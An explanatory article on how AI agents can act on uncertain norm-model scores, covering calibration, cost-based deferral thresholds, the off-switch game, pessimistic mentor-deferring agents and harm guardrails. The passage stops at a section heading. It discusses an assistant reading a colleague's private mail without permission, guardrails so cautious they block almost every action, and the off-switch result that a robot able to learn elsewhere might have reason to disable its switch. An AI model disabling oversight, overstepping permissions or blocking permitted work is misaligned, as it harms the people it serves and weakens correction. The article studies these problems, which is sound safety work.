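# Acting on an uncertain norm model: ensembles, calibrated thresholds and asking a human

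## What a norm model's single score leaves out

A norm model is a machine-learning model that takes a short description of an action in a situation and estimates how acceptable people would find it. Developers can attach one to an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions such as sending messages or opening files. The norm model scores each action the agent might take, and the agent weighs that score against how useful the action is for its task. This way, developers don't have to write a rule for every situation. But norm models make mistakes, and on some questions no single verdict is correct because people disagree. Research on acting under an uncertain norm model covers what an agent should do in such cases, and when it should stop and ask a person.

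Suppose an AI agent working as an office assistant has access to a company's email system and is looking for a missing invoice. The supplier may have sent it to a colleague of the person who set the task, so the assistant considers opening that colleague's mailbox. The norm model returns a norm score of 0.32. This score is the estimated probability that the action breaks a norm, from 0 (certainly fine) to 1 (certainly a violation).

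### Where the score comes from

Most norm models learn from short written situations labelled with human verdicts. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built one such dataset, ETHICS. For its part on everyday morality, paid online workers wrote pairs of scenarios, each a sentence or two long, in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in only one of the two. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. They added longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They then further trained language models that had already learned from general text to predict the labels.

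Norm models have since become more accurate. Delphi, presented by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, learned from 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and matched 92.8% of the verdicts on situations outside its training data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, elicited moral judgments without human labels. They had open models label scenarios, searching for a set of labels in which each verdict was predictable from the rest. On the everyday part of ETHICS, the best set of labels matched the human ones 96% of the time.

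A developer can also prompt a general chat model for a score. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans would give to each of 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Its estimates were closer to the true averages than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was asked to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Even so, average accuracy is no longer the main concern for ordinary American norms.

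### From a score to a choice

Suppose the agent has an estimate Q(a) of how useful an action a is for its task, and the norm model returns a score f(a). A penalty subtracts the score, multiplied by a weight γ:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ · f(a)

A cut-off subtracts a fixed amount, and only when the score exceeds a threshold τ:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a large γ, the cut-off amounts to a ban. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested both forms on agents that play text adventure games. It set τ to 0.39, the value at which its norm model wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable actions in a test set. In a more recent variant, from *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), classifiers shift the action probabilities of an already trained agent, and the developer can tune how much weight the classifiers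 get.

In this example, opening the mailbox has a usefulness of 0.80 and a norm score of 0.32. The assistant could also message the colleague and wait, which has a usefulness of 0.60 and a norm score of 0.02. Under a penalty with γ = 1, the mailbox totals 0.48 and the message 0.58, so the assistant writes the message. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 0.64 and 0.59, so it opens the mailbox. A cut-off of τ = 0.39 also lets it open the mailbox, while τ = 0.30 forbids it. The outcome depends on the developer's choice of γ or τ, and neither formula accounts for why the score is 0.32.

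### Four ways to arrive at 0.32

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in AI agents, argues that one score is too coarse to represent the ways an agent can be unreliable. The mailbox is an example of this.

People may be divided about the action. If 32 of every 100 office workers object to opening the mailbox and the other 68 see no problem, a very good norm model might return exactly 0.32, depending on its labels. A model trained on individual verdicts should approach the share of people who object, while one trained on majority verdicts should return something near 0, because the majority accepts the action. ETHICS contains hardly any such cases, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed them when they built the dataset, so nothing in a model's training on it ties a middling score to a share of people. They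 also tested whether their models' uncertainty could pick out about 1,000 contentious stories. The models scored 56% to 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Later models' scores can't clearly be read as a share of people either. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared model verdicts with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas. The best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people were almost evenly split. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports only low correlations between how much a model's answers vary and how divided people are. If a developer does have grounds to read 0.32 as a split in opinion, more training data will not remove that split. The agent then needs a rule about whose objection counts, and for a private mailbox the owner's presumably counts for more than a stranger's.

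The same score can also come from a lack of relevant data. Few human judgments concern a software assistant with technical access to everybody's mail, and a second norm model with slightly different training might return 0.10 or 0.70. Familiar acts in unfamiliar places raise the same problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares estimates from four models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models estimated the average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. Their estimates of the differences between societies were less than half the measured size, and their estimates of which societies were more accepting correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. When the prompt named no society, the answers were closest to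 the models' own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. An assistant in an Algerian office could therefore be using a score that fits a different society. It needs labelled cases from its own setting, and some caution until it has them.

The description may also omit the fact that would settle the question. "Opening a colleague's mailbox" could mean snooping through private mail or following the instructions of a colleague who went on leave and told everyone to look there for invoices. Hardly anyone who knew the details would hesitate over either case. A few added words can change Delphi's verdict too. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong but "killing a bear to save a child" as okay.

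Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made small additions of this sort to moral dilemmas. They spelled out the benefit of breaking a rule, described the suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Across 22 models, most of the shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards the rule-breaking option. People in a small survey shifted too, but relationships had the largest effect on them, while benefits had the largest effect on most of the models. A model's judgments may therefore match people's on the bare description but differ once details are added.

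Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, propose that agents respond to gaps of this kind by asking follow-up questions instead of only reporting a number. The assistant could check the mailbox's sharing settings or send the colleague a short message. However, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents tend to be overconfident, which weakens the signal that should trigger the question.

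Finally, the score may be inaccurate. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that open-source models systematically rate situations as more wrong than people do. A model can also rank actions well and still give them inaccurate scores. In tests by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the pattern of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4.5 did, but its average error was larger, 0.81 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 9. The remedy is to correct the scale, which requires a record of past scores and human verdicts.

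### Calibration and the two kinds of error

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Likewise, people should judge that 32 of 100 actions with a norm score of 0.32 break a norm. We can check this by sorting past actions into bands by score and counting how many in each band people judged to break a norm. The counts here, for 1,000 office actions, are invented.

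| Norm score | Actions | Average score | People judged it norm-breaking | People judged it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 570 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.32 | 100 | 100 |
| Above 0.4 | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 60 |

In the lowest band, 30 of 600 actions broke a norm, a frequency of 0.05, which matches the average score. The score and frequency also match in the highest band. In the middle band, the average score is 0.32, but half the actions broke a norm. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the actions: 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.036. This figure is small, but all of the error is in the middle band, which contains the mailbox. Guo and colleagues describe a simple repair, histogram binning, which replaces every score in a band with the frequency observed there, so 0.32 becomes 0.50.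 This relies on new cases resembling the old ones, so it helps little in an unfamiliar situation.

A cut-off at 0.4 blocks the 200 actions in the bottom row. Sixty of them are false positives, acceptable actions that the agent blocks. Of the 800 actions it lets through, 130 are false negatives, unacceptable actions that go ahead. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 cuts the false negatives to 30 but raises the false positives to 160. Which cut-off is better depends on the stakes. In the mailbox example, a false positive causes some delay over an invoice, but a false negative means the assistant reads private mail, which can't be undone.

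Even perfect calibration on single steps does not guarantee calibration over whole tasks. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample, and in their own tests, with runs of up to 50 steps, pooling the results hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Perfect calibration also leaves the reason for a score unknown. A hundred actions with a score of 0.32 could be 32 plain violations and 68 innocent acts whose descriptions don't distinguish them, or a hundred actions that about a third of people would object to in each case. With one person judging each action, both groups would yield about 32 objections.

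### Model uncertainty, disagreement and what to do about them

Model uncertainty is doubt that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Disagreement is a real split among people about an action, which a better model would not remove. The two roughly correspond to "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty, but *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cautions that these computational concepts do not measure how certain a group of people is. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the line between reducible and irreducible doubt moves once an agent can ask questions. For example, if the description doesn't say whether the colleague gave permission, more training won't reveal it, but the agent could find out by sending one message. The two kinds of doubt are harder to separate mathematically than to define in words.

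Researchers have worked on four main responses. An agent can combine several norm models in an ensemble and take a wide spread of scores as a warning. This warning fails when the models make the same mistakes. The errors of the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested correlated at 0.29 to 0.60, and all four overrated the acceptability of kissing at the movies. An agent can use a cautious bound, for example by treating the mailbox as if its score were 0.55 when the evidence cannot rule that out. It can handle contested cases separately, for instance by looking for an option that few people object to instead of siding with the majority. Or it can ask a human, which researchers call deferral. This brings in knowledge the model lacks but takes someone's time.

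The evidence on these responses is of four kinds. Theory shows what a rule guarantees under certain assumptions, but not whether a real office meets them. Collections of human judgments show where people agree and how closely norm scores match their judgments, but no agent in these studies acts on the scores. Controlled experiments vary only the rule, so they can show that it caused a change in behaviour. Many of them, however, study reward models (which score how much people would like an AI system's output), robots that are unsure of an instruction, or characters in games. The experimenters in those studies usually have an answer key, which doesn't exist for a contested norm. Observations of deployed agents involve real users and consequences, though they often lack a comparison group. Much of this evidence comes from permission checks, which test whether a user authorised an action. The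 assistant's user may well have authorised a search of all company mail, but the colleague could still object.

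## When an agent should ask, and how often, in theory

An agent that asks a person about every action saves nobody any work, while one that never asks will sooner or later act on a wrong verdict. The simplest theory of deferral puts a price on both. Let c be the cost of a question, mostly the time of the person who answers it, and let e be the cost of an error. Let p be the agent's confidence, the probability that its norm model's verdict on an action is correct. Following the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − p) · e. Asking costs c, provided that the person's answer is always right. The agent should therefore ask when

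(1 − p) · e > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/e

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold. If an error is 20 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. In the mailbox example the norm score was 0.32, so the model's confidence that opening the mailbox is acceptable is 0.68. This is below the threshold, so the assistant should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives a lower expected loss than any other, as long as the agent's confidence is calibrated.

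The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels, which is to reject an input whenever the probability of a label lies between the relative cost of a rejection and 1 minus that cost. With a relative cost of 0.05, a norm-guided agent would go ahead with actions that score below 0.05, block those above 0.95 and ask about everything in between.

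That version treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, which rarely fits a norm judgment. Suppose asking a question has a loss of 1, reading private mail by mistake has a loss of 20, and holding back needlessly has a loss of 2. Going ahead is better than asking when the score is below 1/20 = 0.05, and blocking is better than asking when the score is above 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. The agent now asks only between 0.05 and 0.50. At a score of 0.70, it leaves the mailbox alone without asking, because a needless refusal does little harm.

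Both versions depend on calibration. Suppose the model is overconfident by 0.05, so that it outputs 0.95 when it is right 90% of the time. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 then has an effective threshold of 0.90. If the model is right about a kind of action 92% of the time, it outputs 0.97 and the agent goes ahead. The expected loss is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, compared with 1 for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of such a bias, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

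A constant bias is easy to correct because the developer can subtract it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a norm model that is overconfident only when it calls actions acceptable would need a stricter threshold for those verdicts alone.

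### When the human can be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the human's preference as the right answer, so their rule has no term for human error. Adding one is simple. If the person gives a wrong answer at a rate h, asking costs c + h · e, and the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c/e − h

If an error is 20 times as bad as a question and the person asked is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. This happens to be where the overconfident model ended up, so a developer who ignores both a 5-point overconfidence and a 5% human error rate makes two mistakes that cancel out. For a yes-or-no verdict, a calibrated model's confidence in the more likely answer never drops below 0.5, so in this example asking is never worthwhile once the human error rate h reaches 0.45.

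The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad and that h is the same for every case. The second assumption is doubtful for norms, because cases that are hard for a norm model are often hard for people too. If h varies, the agent has to compare the two error rates case by case and ask when the model's exceeds the human's by more than c/e. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a contested joke in a team chat, and the person has a 38% chance. The gap of 0.02 is less than the c/e of 0.05, so the question isn't worth asking. For an unfamiliar software permission that any employee understands, the rates might be 20% and 2%, and the agent should ask even though its model is less likely to be wrong than it was about the joke.

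Disagreement also makes it unclear what counts as a wrong answer. Suppose 32% of people in an office would object to a colleague opening their mailbox, and the owner's own view settles the matter. The assistant can't tell which group the owner belongs to, so its confidence that the owner wouldn't object is 0.68. If it asks the owner, the error rate h is close to 0 and the threshold is 0.95, so asking is worthwhile. If it asks a random colleague who can only consult their own feelings, the probability that the colleague agrees with the owner is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.56. The error rate is then 0.44 and the threshold drops to 0.51, so asking this colleague is worse than following the model's verdict. Choosing the right person to ask can matter more here than fine-tuning the threshold.

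### A fixed number of questions

The cost-based rule requires a developer to express an error and a question in the same units, and it's hard to say how many minutes of someone's time a breach of privacy is worth. Developers may have a better idea of how many questions people will tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the problem. A designer can set a penalty for each rejection, a maximum average loss on the cases the system decides itself, or a minimum share of cases it must decide. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to reject cases whose expected loss is above a cut-off, and that they differ only in how the cut-off is found.

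A query budget fixes the share of cases that go to a human. If the human can err, the agent should rank cases by the expected loss that a question avoids, (model's error rate − human's error rate) × loss from an error, and ask about those at the top. If an agent asks about a case where the answer avoids a loss of 1 and skips one where it would avoid a loss of 3, swapping them avoids 2 more with the same number of questions. The best selection is one that no such swap can improve.

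Here are five invented office actions, with costs measured in questions.

| Action | Model's error rate | Human's error rate | Cost of an error | Loss avoided by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a colleague's mailbox | 0.32 | 0.02 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Send a client's contract to an outside accountant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 50 | 4.0 |
| Join a meeting uninvited to take notes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Rename a shared file | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.4 |
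| Send a reminder on a Sunday | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.2 |

If the assistant can ask only two questions, it asks about the mailbox and the contract, which avoids an expected loss of 10. If it instead picked the two cases with the least certain verdicts, it would ask about the reminder and the meeting and avoid an expected loss of 0.7.

A developer who sets the cut-off also sets a penalty for each question, perhaps without meaning to. Two questions are the right number if that penalty is between 0.5 and 4, and three make sense only if it is at most 0.5. If interruptions bother people more than that, a budget of three is too large.

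Poor calibration does less harm under a budget than under a fixed threshold. Franc and colleagues show that the budget rule needs only a score that ranks the cases correctly. If a norm model is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere, the ranking stays the same, and the agent asks the same questions when all errors are equally serious. This advantage shrinks when some errors are more serious than others, because a mistake in a probability is then multiplied by a different amount in each row of the table.

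In practice an agent sees its cases one at a time and can't sort a day's work in advance. It can take the cut-off from earlier days, for example the level that 95% of past cases stayed below, but a day of unusual requests will then produce more questions than planned. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when those questions queue up for busy experts. Each question has a direct cost and also lengthens the queue, which delays every later answer. The threshold becomes 1 minus the ratio of a question's full marginal cost to the cost of an error. If a question's direct cost is 1, its effect on the queue adds 3 and an error costs 20, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80. When the queue is full, the system can't ask at all and has to give its own answer. An agent that is about to do something possibly offensive can usually do better by waiting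 or taking a fallback action, but the model doesn't include those options.

Saketos and colleagues also deal with the problem that the system finds out whether it was right only if it asks, and only after the expert has got to the case. If it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level early on, it stops asking about such cases and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far makes plausible. With no answers yet, that is 0, which favours asking. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cases when the accuracy levels are clearly above or below the threshold, and roughly to the square root of that number in the worst case. They assume that experts always give the correct answer. For contested norms, the experts' answers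 would vary, and the algorithm would count that variation as inaccuracy in the model.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

All these rules assume that a developer has built the agent to ask when asking is worthwhile. Researchers worried about more capable systems ask a more basic question, whether an agent pursuing a goal would let a person overrule it at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a simple game. A robot can take an action straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good the result is for that person, but doesn't know how much utility the action would bring. Switching the robot off brings a utility of 0.

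Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.7 and −20 with a probability of 0.3. Acting straight away has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits, a human who knows what they want allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The incentive to wait, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the difference from the robot's next best option:

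Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's utility and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with that utility. In the example, Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is a case of the general result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. The game doesn't subtract any utility for the human's time. If it did, asking would be worthwhile as long as the amount subtracted was no more than Δ.

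The robot has no reason to wait if it is certain that the action is good, or if the human makes too many mistakes. When the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting can't improve on acting, and it is worse if the human might press the switch by mistake. When the robot is uncertain, suppose the human makes the right decision with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting in the example is then worth 7r − 6(1 − r) = 13r − 6, which exceeds the value of acting, 1, only if r is above 7/13, or about 54%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

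For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula that contains both effects:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, as long as the human's decisions track what is good for them. But in their simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, so a developer can't just make it as uncertain as possible. The loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions available. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch,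 gather that information and then decide.

The game fits norm judgments only partly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the condition that the human knows the action's utility and the robot doesn't. A user knows whether they want the invoice, but may have no idea how the colleague who owns the mailbox would feel about the agent opening it. The robot also serves the human who holds the switch. If opening the mailbox is worth +10 to the user and −20 to the colleague, a rational user says yes, so deferring to the user doesn't help the colleague. Disagreement can also remove the incentive to ask. An agent that aims to follow the majority, and already knows that 32% of people object, has nothing to learn from asking one more person.

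### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

The off-switch game has a single decision with known options. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that acts indefinitely in a world it has to learn about, where it can make kinds of mistakes that its designers never thought of. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

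The agent starts with a set of world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after any sequence of actions. The agent gives each hypothesis a degree of belief and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The next table shows an invented, much simplified version for the mailbox. Its last column gives the probability of harm under each hypothesis, which is for a different method described later.

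| Hypothesis about the office | Belief | Value of opening the mailbox | Value of messaging the owner | Probability of harm from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues open each other's mail freely | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| They accept it for urgent work | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| They consider it a serious breach | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

At each step the agent ranks the world-models by belief and keeps the top ones until their total belief exceeds a number β, which sets how pessimistic it is. It then judges each course of action by its lowest value across the world-models it kept. With β = 0.95 it keeps all three. Opening the mailbox has a worst-case value of 0.1 and messaging has 0.6, so the agent writes a message. An agent that averaged over the world-models would have opened the mailbox, since opening has an average value of 0.76. With β = 0.85 the pessimistic agent keeps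 only the top two world-models, the worst case for opening rises to 0.7, and it opens the mailbox too.

A purely pessimistic agent would hardly ever try anything new, so the agent sometimes defers to the mentor. It also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in each, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. It also defers whenever every course of action has a worst-case value of 0.

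Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to 0. Their main safety theorem is that, for any event E in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. This holds even if the designers never thought of E.

The proof relies on a hypothesis that matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards drop to 0 forever once E happens. Until E happens, this hypothesis predicts the agent's observations as well as the truth does, so it stays in the set if β is high enough. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

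The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is the initial belief in the true world-model and k is the initial belief in the special hypothesis divided by w, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (k · w)

With w = 0.10 and k = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every decision for a long initial period, because this raises the agent's belief in the true model before it takes over.

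The theorems also assume that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the agent's hypotheses, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. A large enough set of hypotheses makes the first assumption plausible, but then no computer can carry out the calculation. The results on reward and deferral hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent will take to get close to it.

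For norms, a weakness of the safety theorem is that its protection depends on whether an event has happened before, not on whether the event is good or bad. If the mentor once opens a private mailbox without permission, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't do the same. The theorem also restricts useful actions that nobody has taken before. And E has to be identifiable from the agent's own history of actions and observations, which excludes a colleague's silent resentment.

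The theory allows a mentor who behaves randomly, so it can represent two managers who take turns answering and disagree. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the action with the higher reward more than half the time. This suggests that if the reward depends on finding invoices, and the more permissive manager's answers turn them up faster, the agent would drift towards that manager, and the reward would settle a disagreement it was never meant to settle.

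### Avoiding catastrophe with ever fewer questions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the world-models and the Bayesian calculation. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities, but its objective is to maximise their product over all rounds. Small risks compound, so an agent that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.999 in each round has less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 5,000 rounds.

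Their first result is negative: in general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks towards 0, the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, so that knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely never gets an answer for most regions and has to guess there, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate.

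Under extra conditions the outcome reverses, and both the share of the time the agent asks and its total shortfall compared with the mentor go to 0. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when no catastrophe is possible. What Plaut and colleagues call local generalization must also hold, which means that doing what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

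The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In occasional rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that contradict the answer. In other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has chosen it before in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise it asks. The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits how much damage each departure can do.

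The share of rounds in which the agent asks can take a long time to approach 0. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the proven upper limit on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit after a million rounds is 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10. Real agents might need far fewer questions than these worst-case limits allow, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that an office assistant will soon work alone.

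Local generalization is also a hard condition to satisfy for norms, because a few added words, such as "at her request", can reverse which action is right. The condition can hold if the agent's similarity measure places opening a mailbox with permission far from opening one without it, but a measure based on wording may not. Answers from several people with different standards also don't follow one fixed policy, unless the description of the situation includes who is answering.

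Even when every condition holds, the agent only approaches the mentor's own record. Plaut and colleagues accept this and say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they suggest it may be better not to build the application. People can at least agree afterwards that a catastrophe such as a robot crash happened. But an agent that learns from a rude manager would become rude too, and its shortfall measured against that manager would be 0.

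### Blocking an action because of its possible harm

An agent with no mentor available can instead rely on a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an action if the risk of harm is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bases such a guardrail on worst-case reasoning. The paper compares the problem to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, so the guardrail uses the committee's highest estimate of harm, which can't be lower than the correct member's. A single alarmist could then block every action, so the method leaves out members whose theories are too implausible.

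In the mailbox table, the average probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18. A guardrail that rejects anything above 0.25 would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues' first method multiplies each hypothesis's degree of belief by its predicted harm and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. The products are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so it picks the third, whose harm estimate is 0.90, and the guardrail blocks the action. They prove that with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the estimate chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next.

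Their second method doesn't need independence. It ranks the hypotheses by belief and keeps each one whose belief is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among those it kept. With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis stays and the estimate is 0.90. With α = 0.20, it drops out, the estimate falls to 0.20, and the guardrail allows the action. For the bound to hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the initial belief in the true hypothesis. If that belief was 0.10 and the developer wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.005.

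Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds, in which too large a reward sets off an explosion and ends the game. Across 10,000 games, a very small α blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the worst-case guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the hypotheses. In this game, then, an agent with the guarantee did very little. They list overcaution first among the open problems.

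When applied to norms, the worst-case rule responds to uncertainty between models and can miss disagreement among people altogether. If all three hypotheses implied that 32% of colleagues would object to opening the mailbox, and harm means that a randomly chosen colleague objects, then the average and highest estimates would both be 0.32 and the rule would add no extra caution. If the hypotheses instead differ over whose objection counts, the rule adopts the strictest view that is still plausible, and a small group could veto almost anything. Someone has to decide beforehand which of these situations the agent is in.

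A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explicitly leaves that decision to people. It proposes training a system that only predicts, with no goal for which it would choose its predictions, and using those predictions in a guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language. Before releasing an output, the system predicts the probability P of that event if it releases the output and if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the output when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(P/(1 − P)), by at least a threshold α, which is unrelated to the α of the 2024 bound. The same check can apply to an agent's actions if there is a safe fallback action to compare them with.

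Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare harms. With a threshold of α = 0.7, it withholds outputs that roughly double the odds of harm or more. An output that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the log-odds by 2.3, so the guardrail withholds it. One that raises the probability from 40% to 50% increases them by 0.4, so the guardrail allows it, although it adds about 100 times as much to the probability of harm. This scale could be too lenient for contested norms, where an objection is often quite likely whatever the agent does. The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, as it would be if the missing invoice were due today.

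This guardrail relies on a prediction that averages over hypotheses, unlike the 2024 bound. If "harm" could mean several things, the predictor is supposed to spread probability across the readings, so that a plausible dangerous one raises the estimate but doesn't determine it alone. This is less likely to paralyse an agent than always using the strictest reading, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee for each action.

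The safety theorem in the 2026 paper covers a different risk, that training produces a predictor which underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It limits the probability of this to at most the product of two quantities: how common such predictors are before training, among those that fit the training target about equally well, and how much training can favour them. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but haven't measured either in a working system. They exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the kind a norm model would make if it had no examples from the assistant's office.

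## Setting thresholds by conformal calibration

In conformal calibration, a developer collects past cases with human verdicts, measures how far off the norm model was on each, and sets the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. This doesn't require calibrated norm scores, as the cost-based threshold does, or a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, as the worst-case bounds do. It works even with a poor model, although the agent will then have to ask a person more often.

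### Split conformal prediction on a norm model

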